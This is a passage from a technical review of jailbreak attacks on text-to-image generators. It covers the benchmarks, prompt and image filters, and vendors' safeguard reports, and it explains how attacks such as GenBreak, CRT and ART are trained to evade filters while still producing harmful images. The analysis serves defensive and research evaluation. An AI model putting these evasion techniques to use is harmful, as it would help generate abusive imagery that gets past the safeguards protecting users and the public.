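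In the same exercise, besides rejecting I2P prompts, the annotators rejected 371 of 500 prompts from the forum 4chan and 1,101 of 2,020 from DiffusionDB, a large public collection of user prompts. They rejected none of the 200 from SneakyPrompt, all of which were sexual.

T2I-RiskyPrompt builds the check into the dataset. Zhang and colleagues read the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies, and sorted the risks into six categories with 14 subcategories:

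- **Pornography:** explicit and borderline
- **Violence:** weapons and conflict, and blood
- **Disturbing content:** terrifying and other
- **Illegal activities:** drug crimes, illegal trade, theft and robbery, and other
- **Copyright infringement:** logos and cartoon characters
- **Political sensitivity:** political figures and political metaphors

The researchers began with 12,251 prompts, clarified the wording and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o then proposed categories, which people verified. To check each prompt's validity, the researchers used it to generate two images with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and people discarded the prompt if the intended risk did not appear. This left 6,432 prompts.

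The check favours the two generators Zhang and colleagues used for it, because they dropped any prompt that worked only on other models. With two images per prompt, 92% of the final set produced a risky image on Stable Diffusion 3 and 89% on FLUX, compared with 79% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The selection can't explain the whole gap, since three other recent generators scored between 88% and 90%. But a researcher who used this set to measure transfer from a new model to an old one would start with prompts that suit the new one.

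### A detector that knows what to look for

People also wrote down what made each risky image risky, such as a visible weapon or a particular company's logo. Zhang and colleagues used these notes to build a detector. They give a multimodal model the image and the note for its prompt, and ask whether the image contains what the note describes. The table compares this detector with two older ones and with the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given only a general definition of the category.

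| Type of image | Q16 | LAION's NSFW detector | Qwen with definition | Qwen with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 11% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Blood | 89% | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| Political figures | 33% | 0% | 97% | 96% |
| Logos | 0% | 0% | 64% | 95% |
| Illegal trade | 21% | 23% | 2% | 86% |
| Average of all 14 types | 48% | 17% | 71% | 92% |

The notes made almost no difference for pornography, blood and political figures, which the model already recognised. They helped most where the definition doesn't say what the harm looks like. A picture of illegal trade might show two people exchanging a bag in a dark street, which is a crime only because of the story behind it. It's unclear how much harm such a picture does, since it could be a still from a television drama.

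The average of 91.8% measures accuracy on risky images only. A detector that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on the same test, so the figure can't be used in the correction formula without a false positive rate. Telling a model exactly what to look for could also make it more likely to report it. A larger model isn't necessarily better at the task. The seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which is more than twice as large, averaged 77% with the notes.

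The method also needs a note for every prompt, so it can't judge an image that comes without one. It measures whether the attacker got the requested image, and can miss other kinds of harm.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

All these detectors label images as either harmful or harmless, which discards information that researchers sometimes had about how harmful an image was. For example, people rated the images behind Q16 on a graded scale, but an image they found mildly wrong received the same training label as one that horrified them. Q16's probability doesn't restore the difference, because it measures how well an image fits the harmful category, not how severe the harm is. Raising the threshold on a score like this may select images that fit the category more clearly rather than more harmful ones.

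Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. Quaye and colleagues defined violent imagery in the Adversarial Nibbler competition as vivid, brutal and realistic. T2I-RiskyPrompt's blood category covers any image that shows blood, including medical and stylised pictures. A cartoon wound could therefore count as a successful attack under T2I-RiskyPrompt's definition but as harmless under Adversarial Nibbler's. Qu and colleagues labelled images by content and intention, regardless of style, but they call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form.

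T2I-RiskyPrompt isn't entirely consistent about whether context matters. Its definition of explicit pornography requires an intent to arouse, but the most common note in that category covers exposed nudity regardless of context or artistic intent. Its category for political figures includes official portraits, which may break a particular company's rules but hardly harm anyone. A success rate averaged over such categories counts harmful images together with images that only break a policy.

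Whether the image shows a real person matters at least as much. In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread widely online. NudeNet would label such an image the same way as a nude of an invented person, although only the first has an identifiable victim. Adversarial Nibbler's labels are more detailed, because participants and raters also recorded which group an image targeted, such as people of a certain religion, gender or nationality.

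A single label also hides disagreement between the people who assigned it. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three of the UnsafeBench authors labelled its images and reached a kappa of 0.47, which they describe as moderate. Two of them judged each image, and the third settled disagreements. The published labels don't show whether a decision was unanimous or split, so a detector that gives the outvoted annotator's answer is marked wrong.

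Quaye and colleagues consider any definition of harm subjective. To check their raters' work, they mixed in examples with known answers. On average, the raters gave the expected answer for 92% of these images but only 82% of the prompts. Five raters judged each image, and reporting how many of them found it harmful would give readers more information than reporting only the majority's verdict. This would require no additional ratings.

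### Harmful words in a harmless picture

Most detectors look for objects and scenes, but recent generators can write paragraphs of legible text inside a picture. An image of an ordinary office could contain a fraudulent notice or dangerous instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, call this an inscriptive jailbreak and present one such attack, ETCH. Detectors trained on violent or sexual scenes tend to miss the harm because the scene itself is harmless, so a judge has to read and understand the text.

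Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and also asked three volunteers to assess images. GPT-4o agreed with the volunteers' consensus 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. These figures are consistent if chance agreement is 50%, since (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.85.

This is good support for using GPT-4o on this task, but it isn't comparable with UnsafeBench's 0.47, which measures agreement among people. Comparing a model with the volunteers' consensus doesn't show how often they disagreed with one another. The harm from written content can also depend on whether the text is correct. A fraudulent notice only needs to look convincing, but dangerous instructions do the most harm if they work, and a volunteer without specialist knowledge can't tell whether they would.

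## What the filters stop, and what independent tests of the attacks found

The people who design an attack usually also choose the filters it is tested against. Jin and colleagues designed none of the attacks in JailbreakDiffBench, so their results are a useful check on the attack designers' claims. They measured what a dozen prompt filters catch, then ran five published attacks against one fixed pair of safeguards.

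### What prompt filters catch and what they block by mistake

The test set had 15,750 prompts, of which 10,000 were innocent prompts from real users, 3,750 were ordinary harmful requests, and 2,000 were adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the gradient attack that matches text embeddings. The published score for harmful prompts combines the last two groups, so the two middle columns below separate them using the benchmark's results by category.

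| Filter | All harmful prompts caught | Ordinary requests caught | MMA-Diffusion prompts caught | Innocent prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16% | 17% | 13% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83% | 77% | 96% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63% | 46% | 97% | 2.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 41% | 21% | 78% | 1.1% |
| Azure moderation | 32% | 17% | 61% | 0.2% |
| Google moderation | 76% | 74% | 80% | 9.6% |
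| OpenAI moderation | 44% | 30% | 70% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% | 93% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77% | 69% | 91% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 89% | 93% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 87% | 84% | 91% | 28.7% |

The word list missed most harmful prompts, including about 70% of the sexual requests, which should be the easiest for it to catch. The three trained classifiers score higher overall than on ordinary requests because they catch almost all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. That attack was designed to evade word lists, but the classifiers look at a prompt's meaning rather than its spelling.

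Half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts were edited versions with the non-dictionary words deleted. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of the originals but only 88% of the edited versions. The non-dictionary words may have made the originals easier to catch, though deleting them may also have made some prompts less harmful.

The commercial services differ mainly in how cautious they are and what they cover. Google's service flagged 93% of requests about illegal activities, while OpenAI's flagged 12%. Neither did well on copyright (30% and 5%), which a general moderation service probably isn't meant to detect.

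GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than any other model but also blocked more than half of the innocent ones. Adding a few labelled examples to the instructions roughly halved the false alarms for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by four to seven points. Llama-Guard-3, which the table omits, flagged nothing. This looks like a fault in the test, since the model's reported accuracy is 68% and a filter that passed everything would score 63%. All these models are old, so the results are more useful for showing the trade-off between catching harmful prompts and blocking innocent ones than for ranking the models.

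False alarms matter more on a real service than in a balanced test, because most users are innocent. If a share π of requests is harmful, and TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and innocent prompts that the filter blocks, then

share of blocked prompts that are harmful = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

If one request in a thousand is harmful, only 0.6% of the prompts blocked by GPT-4o-mini would be harmful, compared with 24% for OpenAI's moderation service, even though that service misses more than half of the harmful prompts. People make four billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). If each image were a separate innocent request, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly refuse about 550 million requests a week, and the moderation service 5.6 million. Companies therefore have a strong reason to accept a filter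 that misses many harmful prompts.

### Five attacks against one pair of filters

For the attack test, Jin and colleagues used 400 harmful prompts, 50 from each of eight categories. They left out copyright because people find it hard to verify. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and MHSC, the multi-headed classifier, checked the images. GPT-4o then labeled the delivered images as harmful or not, and people verified the labels. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 follow.

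| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful, according to GPT-4o | Harmful, confirmed by people | Images that match the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 30% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 58% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 37% |
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% | 35% |

PGJ and DACA, which rewrite requests with a language model, got past both filters more than half the time. But only one in nine of PGJ's delivered images was harmful, and one in seven of DACA's. These shares are low partly because the image checker removes harmful images before they reach the judge. If it caught 54% of them here, as it did in the benchmark's separate detector test, PGJ's prompts produced a harmful image about 12% of the time. Most of PGJ's rewrites evidently passed because they no longer contained a harmful request.

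Ring-A-Bell got two of 400 prompts through, and people judged neither image harmful. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its random tokens, which a language model easily detects. Ring-A-Bell was designed to test concept erasure, so this result is little evidence of how well it tests that.

For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate equals the success rate on every generator in the test. This would mean that every image these attacks got through was harmful, which is hard to believe when generation starts from random noise. The paper doesn't explain why the rates match. The researchers may have counted a bypass for these attacks only when the image was harmful. If so, the bypass rates for these attacks aren't comparable with those for PGJ and DACA.

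Human verification lowered GPT-4o's rate by at most half a percentage point on each of the seven generators, or two prompts in 400. It never raised the rate, even though GPT-4o misses about one harmful image in seven, so the annotators probably reviewed only the images that GPT-4o had flagged. Such a review would expose false alarms but not misses.

The success rate also counts harmful images that don't match the original request, although the benchmark's definition of success requires a match. The match scores in the last column apparently cover more than the successful images, so they can't be combined exactly with the success rates. If DACA's harmful images matched as often as its images in general, its success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would fall from 8.25% to about 2.5%. Harmful images probably match more often than that, so the success rate with a match required should be between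 those two figures.

The test did not include unaltered requests, but the filter comparison allows a rough estimate of how often they would pass. GPT-4o-mini caught about 83% of unaltered requests in these eight categories, so about 17% would pass it. Between 8% and 16% of all unaltered requests would also pass the image checker, depending on how many of the resulting images were harmful. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion passed 5% to 8% of the time, so they may have been no better than asking directly when the filter is a language model.

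### Why the choice of generator made little difference

The next table shows the success rate, according to GPT-4o, on each generator.

| Generator | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | PGJ | DACA | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 4.75% | 5.75% | 8.25% | 0.50% |
| SDXL 0.9 | 6.75% | 5.00% | 3.50% | 4.75% | 0.75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 8.00% | 5.25% | 4.25% | 6.00% | 0.50% |
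| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 7.50% | 4.75% | 6.00% | 7.50% | 0.50% |
| HunyuanDiT | 8.25% | 4.25% | 1.75% | 7.00% | 0.75% |
| CogView3-Plus | 8.25% | 5.00% | 3.25% | 6.50% | 0.75% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8.25% | 4.25% | 3.25% | 4.75% | 0.75% |

The bypass rate for a given attack differs by only a few points between generators, although they come from several companies and use different text encoders. Averaged over the five attacks, the rate was 24.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 23.4% on SDXL and 24.6% on HunyuanDiT, which doesn't support Jin and colleagues' suggestion that the two oldest generators are more vulnerable.

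The fixed filters explain much of this. PGJ and DACA write their prompts without consulting the target, so the GPT-4o-mini filter could receive the same text whichever generator it was protecting. A prompt that gets past this filter has cleared the main obstacle on all seven systems. The result suggests that an attacker could reuse prompts across generators behind the same filter, but it doesn't show that the prompts would get past a different filter.

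Similar success rates also don't show that the generators respond alike. When a filter stops most prompts, the success rate is low on every generator, which leaves little room for differences. Among PGJ's prompts that passed both filters, 12% gave a harmful image on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium but only 3% on HunyuanDiT. Two generators could also each produce 20 harmful images from entirely different prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many prompts succeeded on both.

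### Which attacks each kind of filter misses

Zhang and colleagues used T2I-RiskyPrompt to test filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted the prompts that still produced at least one risky image in two attempts. The table shows four of the 14 categories.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Blood | Logos | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 85% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
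| Word list | 2% | 22% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Text classifier | 1% | 28% | 26% | 63% | 25% |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 17% | 84% | 67% | 74% | 66% |
| Q16 | 83% | 25% | 18% | 72% | 51% |
| All four together | 0% | 18% | 11% | 2% | 9% |

(The paper prints an average of 17% for the text classifier, but its 14 category scores average 25%.)

The word list was the best single filter in this test but the worst working filter in JailbreakDiffBench, because the two tests used different lists. Jin and colleagues used a ready-made list. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o extract keywords from the test's own prompts, then used the results to build a list of more than 1,000 entries, including every logo, cartoon character and political figure that the prompts name. The list recognises 93% of those prompts, which is unsurprising since it was built from them. Several entries are everyday words, but the test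 included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure how many of those the list would block.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk is easier to detect in prompts than in images. That may hold for this collection, whose prompts they had polished to make the risky meaning clear. The advantage of checking prompts shrinks or disappears with adversarial prompts, which are written to hide that meaning.

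Tests with five attacks found a different weakness in each kind of text filter. The word list was vulnerable to MMA-Diffusion, which replaces listed words with invented ones. But MMA-Diffusion did worst of the five against the text classifier, because its prompts still resemble prohibited requests in the classifier's feature space. The classifier was vulnerable to prompts rewritten by a language model, especially to MJA's metaphors. All five attacks did better against the two image filters than against the text filters. Some prompts got past all four filters combined.

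The first half of this pattern agrees well with JailbreakDiffBench, where the word list caught 13% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts and two of the classifiers caught at least 96%. The finding about MJA needs more caution, because some of the same researchers designed that attack. The paper also presents the attack results only as charts, which makes small differences hard to check.

### Adding layers, and what they cost

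Since different filters miss different attacks, the obvious defence is to use several. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of harmful requests that two checks miss, f₁ and f₂ are the shares of innocent ones they block, and their errors are independent, then

- harmful requests that get through = m₁ × m₂
- innocent requests blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

GPT-4o-mini misses 16% of harmful prompts as a prompt filter, and GPT-4o misses 14% of harmful images as an image judge. Together they would miss about 2% of harmful requests, but they would block 16% of innocent ones. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's moderation service would raise the share of harmful requests missed to 8% and lower the share of innocent requests blocked to 3%. A lenient prompt filter can therefore be reasonable when a strong image judge follows it.

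The filters' errors aren't independent, however, and prompts that get past one filter tend to get past the others. For terrifying content in T2I-RiskyPrompt, the formula predicts that about 2% of prompts would get past all four filters, but 18% did. On average, adding the other three filters to the word list reduced the share of risky prompts that got through only from 12% to 9%.

A judge that checks the finished image avoids some of this overlap. It can catch a harmful picture whether the prompt used invented words or a metaphor. But this adds delay and expense, because the service has to generate every image before rejecting it. Mediasat reported that the fast version of OpenAI's Images 2.6 can finish a low-quality image in six seconds, so a judge as slow as LlavaGuard would take twice as long as the generator. Jin and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on different hardware, but a service would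 still need something faster.

Another defence is to retrain a filter on adversarial prompts that people have already found. Jin and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a large language model writes training examples for a small classifier. The classifier could gain some of the larger model's ability to judge prompts while needing much less computation. Retraining should work best against attacks whose prompts look alike, such as MMA-Diffusion, and less well against metaphors, which are harder to tell from artists' ordinary prompts. Neither benchmark retrained a prompt filter on the attacks it tested, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

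Developers can also protect the generator itself, but this also has drawbacks. Among the nine methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, MACE gave strong protection against most kinds of harm but lowered the score for how well images match harmless prompts from 31.0 to 25.1. TRCE, another fine-tuning method, kept that score at 30.5. Cartoon characters were difficult for every method to block. On the model edited with SPEED, 85% of the prompts for them worked, compared with 83% on the unprotected model.

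Some developers seem to build this kind of protection into their models before release, mostly against sexual content. PixArt produced explicit pornography for 21% of the relevant prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but bloody images for 91%. Its pictures often failed to show what the explicit prompts described, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of safeguards in the weights.

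### What OpenAI and Google publish

ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, runs checks before and after generating an image. OpenAI also reports retraining its safety model on feedback and monitoring use after images are generated. The company can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse involving biological risks.

The table shows some of the results by category from the company's whole-system test of Sunburst, the more detailed of the two models.

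| Category | Safe image | Request or image blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The overall rate of unsafe images was 1.41% for Flare, the faster model, and 1.64% for the earlier Images 2.0. None of the differences in this rate is statistically significant. The counts within categories are tiny: the percentages for sexual content imply about 193 prompts, with one unsafe image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0.

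The system blocked nearly all the sexual requests, while most violent requests produced a safe image. Requests for images of wrongdoing produced unsafe images at the highest rate, perhaps because whether a picture shows a crime often depends on context, as with illegal trade in T2I-RiskyPrompt.

These rates are far below the 5% to 8% that the better attacks achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the two tests aren't comparable. OpenAI wrote its own prompts, applied its own policies and used automated labels that it admits may contain errors. It also used a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker can rewrite a prompt after each refusal.

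The published results don't include a false-alarm rate either. The column for blocked requests counts everything the safeguards stopped, whether or not the image would have been unsafe, and the test had no harmless prompts. For GPT-4o's image tool in 2025, OpenAI turned conversations from human red teaming into automated tests and scored them for both unsafe output and refusals of acceptable requests. A similar score for the current models would show how often they refuse acceptable requests while keeping their rate of unsafe images low.

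According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI tested Images 2.6 with 3,077 difficult prompts, and the safeguards let through a violating image for 1.72% of them with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. OpenAI found no significant overall change from version 2.5. The new model can also make short animations, in which the movement may break the rules even if every frame is harmless. OpenAI has set stricter rules for some animations but acknowledges that such violations are still hard to detect.

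Google DeepMind describes the safeguards for Nano Banana 2, one of its image models, in general terms: filtering of the training data, red teaming, and evaluations of content safety, child safety and representation. An invisible watermark called SynthID marks the images as AI-generated, which helps people trace a harmful image but doesn't stop the model from generating it.

There is little independent evidence on Google's models. *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* reports frequent unsafe output from the first version, but it covers only eight cases, with 24 attempts and 21 images. Two people reviewed each image, which makes the labels more trustworthy, but the sample is too small for a reliable rate. A user from the lingerie and sleepwear trade complains of the opposite problem in *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, saying that the model blocks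 ordinary product pictures. Google has since replaced Nano Banana 2 with version 2.1 in its Gemini app. No independent tests of the new version were available at launch, according to Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*.

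## Attacks that optimise evasion and harm together

In JailbreakDiffBench, PGJ's rewritten prompts often passed the filters but rarely produced harmful images. Other attacks produce harmful images, but from prompts that filters easily stop. Wang and colleagues see this trade-off as the central weakness of earlier work, because a company with filters needs to know about prompts that both pass them and produce harmful images. They designed GenBreak to find such prompts by rewarding evasion and harm together.

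### Harmful but blocked, or delivered but harmless

Wang and colleagues' main example of a harmful but easily blocked attack is CRT (curiosity-driven red teaming), which comes from research on chatbots. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, train a small language model to write prompts and use a toxicity classifier to score another model's replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find one prompt that works and then repeat it, so they add terms for variety:

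reward = R(y) + novelty(x) + randomness bonus − β · drift

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and R(y) is the classifier's score. Novelty is higher when x shares less wording and meaning with earlier prompts. Drift measures how far the writing model has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift, which keeps the prompts close to natural language. The formula has no term for filters, so if y is an image, an explicit request can score as highly as a disguised one.

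*ART* (2024) instead aims to protect ordinary users, who may receive an unsafe image without asking for one. A vision-language model suggests changes to the prompt based on each image, and a language model makes them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 88% of ART's prompts passed four text detectors, and 56% of all its prompts both passed and produced an unsafe image.

That test had no filter on the generator and counted a safe prompt as a success if any of six detectors flagged any of its five images. Under this lenient criterion, even ordinary photo captions succeeded 6% of the time. ART's success rate therefore can't be compared directly with results based on one image per prompt and an average of several detectors.

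Wang and colleagues retrained CRT to attack image generators and tested it alongside ART on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with filters in place. CRT's images for violence had an average harm score of 0.92 out of 1, but only 1.4% of its prompts got a sufficiently harmful image past the filters. ART's images averaged 0.18, and 8% of its prompts succeeded.

CRT's failure may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues trained it. They had it write prompts from example requests, many of them explicit, which may have pushed it towards explicit wording. When ART's designers trained their own version of CRT, 91% of its prompts passed text detectors, and nearly half of those produced an image that at least one detector flagged, so rewarding harm alone doesn't always lead to explicit wording. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *PixJail* that results from different papers are generally hard to reproduce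 and compare, because each depends on a whole pipeline of rewriting, generation, filtering and judging.

### A bonus that depends on harm

GenBreak also trains a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of prompts from one example request and sends them to a surrogate, an open generator with filters attached. Training then makes the prompts that earned more than the group's average more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of these terms:

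- the harm score of the image, R(y), averaged over up to three detectors
- R(y) again if no filter flags the prompt or the image, and otherwise zero
- R(y) again if the prompt contains no word from a list of sensitive terms, and otherwise zero
- diversity terms for wording, meaning and appearance

Smaller terms discourage gibberish and stray symbols, which the model could otherwise use to make its prompts look varied.

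The second term is the main difference from CRT. A simpler design would add a fixed bonus whenever a prompt passes. The invented example below shows why that can go wrong. The disguised prompt passes only 40% of the time because the image checker's result depends on the picture generated. Each total is the average reward when the harm score and the bonus both have a weight of 1.

| Prompt | Harm score | Chance of passing | Total with fixed bonus | Total with bonus scaled by harm |
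|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Disguised | 0.6 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

With the fixed bonus, the harmless prompt gets the highest reward, so training would favour prompts that pass the filter but produce nothing harmful. The disguised prompt gets the highest reward when the bonus is scaled, and the harmless prompt gets the lowest.

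In this example, the fixed bonus ranks the disguised prompt first only with a weight between 0.5 and 0.83. The explicit prompt ranks first below that range, and the harmless one above it. The scaled bonus ranks the disguised prompt first at any weight above 0.83, and no weight puts the harmless prompt ahead of it. The third term in GenBreak's reward increases the disguised prompt's lead over the explicit one, assuming that only the explicit prompt contains a listed word.

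Training requires gray-box access, which commercial services don't provide, so GenBreak has to train on a surrogate model and rely on its prompts transferring to the target. Its reward has no term for matching the original request, so any sufficiently harmful image in the right category can count as a success, which is a looser standard than JailbreakDiffBench's full definition.

### Results on the surrogates

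Wang and colleagues first attacked Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was protected by two text classifiers and Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker. At a threshold of 0.5, GenBreak's toxic bypass rate was 61% for nudity, 90% for violence and 85% for hate. For nudity, SneakyPrompt's rate was 5% and PGJ's was 4%, and their images had average harm scores of about 0.2.

The next table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with the same filters. Each cell gives the toxic bypass rate, followed by the average harm score of the images.

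| Attack | Nudity | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for harm alone | 5.5% / 0.93 | 0.1% / 1.00 | 99.1% / 0.99 |
| CRT | 25.2% / 0.85 | 1.4% / 0.92 | 86.7% / 0.89 |
| ART | 0.8% / 0.07 | 8.0% / 0.18 | 4.6% / 0.06 |
| PGJ | 5.0% / 0.21 | 18.8% / 0.42 | 9.4% / 0.08 |
| GenBreak | 80.7% / 0.90 | 89.5% / 0.93 | 95.0% / 0.94 |

The results for nudity and violence fit the trade-off between harm and evasion well. The two methods that reward harm without regard to filters score high on harm but mostly fail to get past them, while ART and PGJ produce much milder images. Only GenBreak scores high on both harm and evasion.

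The results for hate were different. Reinforcement learning for harm alone succeeded 99% of the time, though it wrote almost the same prompt over and over. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same method succeeded only 19% of the time. An attack that settles on one prompt does very well or very badly depending on whether that prompt passes. But CRT's prompts for hate were varied, and 87% of them succeeded too, so these filters evidently did little to stop requests for hateful images. GenBreak's advantage for hate lies mainly in its wording, since 89% of its prompts succeeded without using a listed word, while none of CRT's did.

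Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributes. Without the bonus for passing filters, GenBreak's prompts often failed to pass them. Without the word-list term, GenBreak went back to explicit vocabulary, and without the diversity terms it settled too early on a few prompts.

GenBreak struggled to produce nudity on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium without listed words, so Wang and colleagues strengthened the word-list term for that case. The prompts then became much more alike in meaning, scoring 0.19 on a diversity measure on which CRT scored 0.76. The 81% success rate for nudity therefore comes largely from variations on a few ideas.

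These tests mostly show that the training worked. They used the same filters, example requests and image detectors as GenBreak's training. The toxic bypass rate also measures nearly the same thing as the training bonus for passing, but with a threshold instead of a sliding score. The other attacks had no such advantage, so the size of GenBreak's lead on the surrogates is a poor guide to its lead elsewhere.

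### Transfer to three commercial services

Wang and colleagues then tried the prompts on Leonardo.Ai, fal.ai and Stability AI's service. For each category of harm, they drew 100 prompts at random from the earlier tests and tried each once. Unlike the tests of ICER and Prompting4Debugging, the draw wasn't restricted to prompts that had succeeded, so the rates reflect GenBreak's typical output rather than its best. The table shows toxic bypass rates.

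| Service | Attack | Nudity | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai | GenBreak | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Leonardo.Ai | PGJ | 8% | 36% | 5% |
| fal.ai | GenBreak | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| fal.ai | PGJ | 11% | 47% | 6% |
| Stability AI | GenBreak | 47% | – | – |

Allowing only one attempt per prompt is a strict test. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later attack, counts a success within eight attempts and reports an improvement from 25% to 43% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 43% within eight attempts would correspond to about 7% per attempt. JANUS was tested on a different generator with different judges, so these figures don't show which of the two attacks is more effective.

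The toxic bypass rate combines two things, which a simple division can separate:

harmful share of delivered images = toxic bypass rate / bypass rate

On Leonardo.Ai, 80 of GenBreak's 100 prompts for nudity returned an image, and 70 of those images (87.5%) scored above the threshold for harm. About 7% of the images from ART's prompts were harmful, so at most about seven of its 100 prompts produced a harmful image.

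This share is the most direct measure of whether delivered images are harmful or merely unblocked, but it doesn't measure how often an attack gets through. An attack that produced one harmful image and 99 refusals would have a harmful share of 100%. The share also depends on the service's image checker, as PGJ's low share in JailbreakDiffBench did.

GenBreak's success rate varied most between services for nudity, ranging from 30% to 70%. The rates on Leonardo.Ai and fal.ai differed by 13 points for violence and 10 for hate. Companies put more effort into blocking nudity than most other harms, but their results seem uneven.

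For hate on fal.ai, CRT outperformed GenBreak, 90% to 75%. CRT never learned to avoid filters, so its results roughly approximate those of direct requests. Its 90% rate suggests that fal.ai hardly filtered hateful requests. If so, GenBreak's careful wording may have produced milder images without helping it evade filters. Plain requests would have been a better baseline than CRT.

### Sampling error and the choice of services

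With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine points for a rate of 30% or 70% and about ten for 47%. The differences between services are therefore mostly real for nudity but could be partly chance for violence and hate. CRT's 15-point lead on fal.ai has a margin of about ten points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The harmful share of 87.5% is based on 80 images, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

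These margins account only for the random sampling of prompts. GenBreak trains a separate model for each generator and category, and another training run might produce different kinds of prompts that transfer better or worse. If the prompts are variations on a few themes, 100 of them also provide less information than 100 unrelated ones.

Two of the three services offered versions of FLUX.1, and none belongs to the companies with the most users. The conference version of the paper, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, partly addresses this lack of variety by adding nudity tests on Google's Nano Banana Pro and on Seedream 4.5, another commercial generator. GenBreak again did better than the other attacks. The results appear only in a chart and don't cover violence or hate, and Google has since released newer image models.

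The newer version also compares GenBreak with PGJ on commercial services, where GenBreak's lead looks smaller for violence than for nudity. On fal.ai, PGJ succeeded on 47% of prompts for violence, against 80% for GenBreak. Only 7% of PGJ's prompts succeeded without using a word on the keyword list, compared with 73% of GenBreak's. That difference matters if a service blocks prompts containing listed words, but fal.ai evidently let many of them through.

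Wang and colleagues have published their code, which makes it easier for others to repeat the tests. They plan to release the attack prompts only to people who give contact details and explain why they want them.

### When the detector is also the reward

The harm scores are open to more serious doubt, because GenBreak was trained to raise scores from NudeNet, MHSC and LlavaGuard, and the main results use the same three detectors. Those results may therefore count as successes some images that the detectors wrongly rate as harmful.

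Hong and colleagues' work on chatbots shows how this can happen. Their program found 196 prompts that led Llama 2, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies, to give replies that a classifier labelled toxic. In one of the printed examples, the chatbot told the user that a medical career wasn't realistic because the user was a language model. This reply is confused but hardly toxic, yet the classifier gave it a 94% chance of being toxic.

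In the same study, 16 people tried to provoke toxic replies from Llama 2, and none scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the program's strength. But the program could equally have scored well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes, while the people were trying to get replies that were actually toxic.

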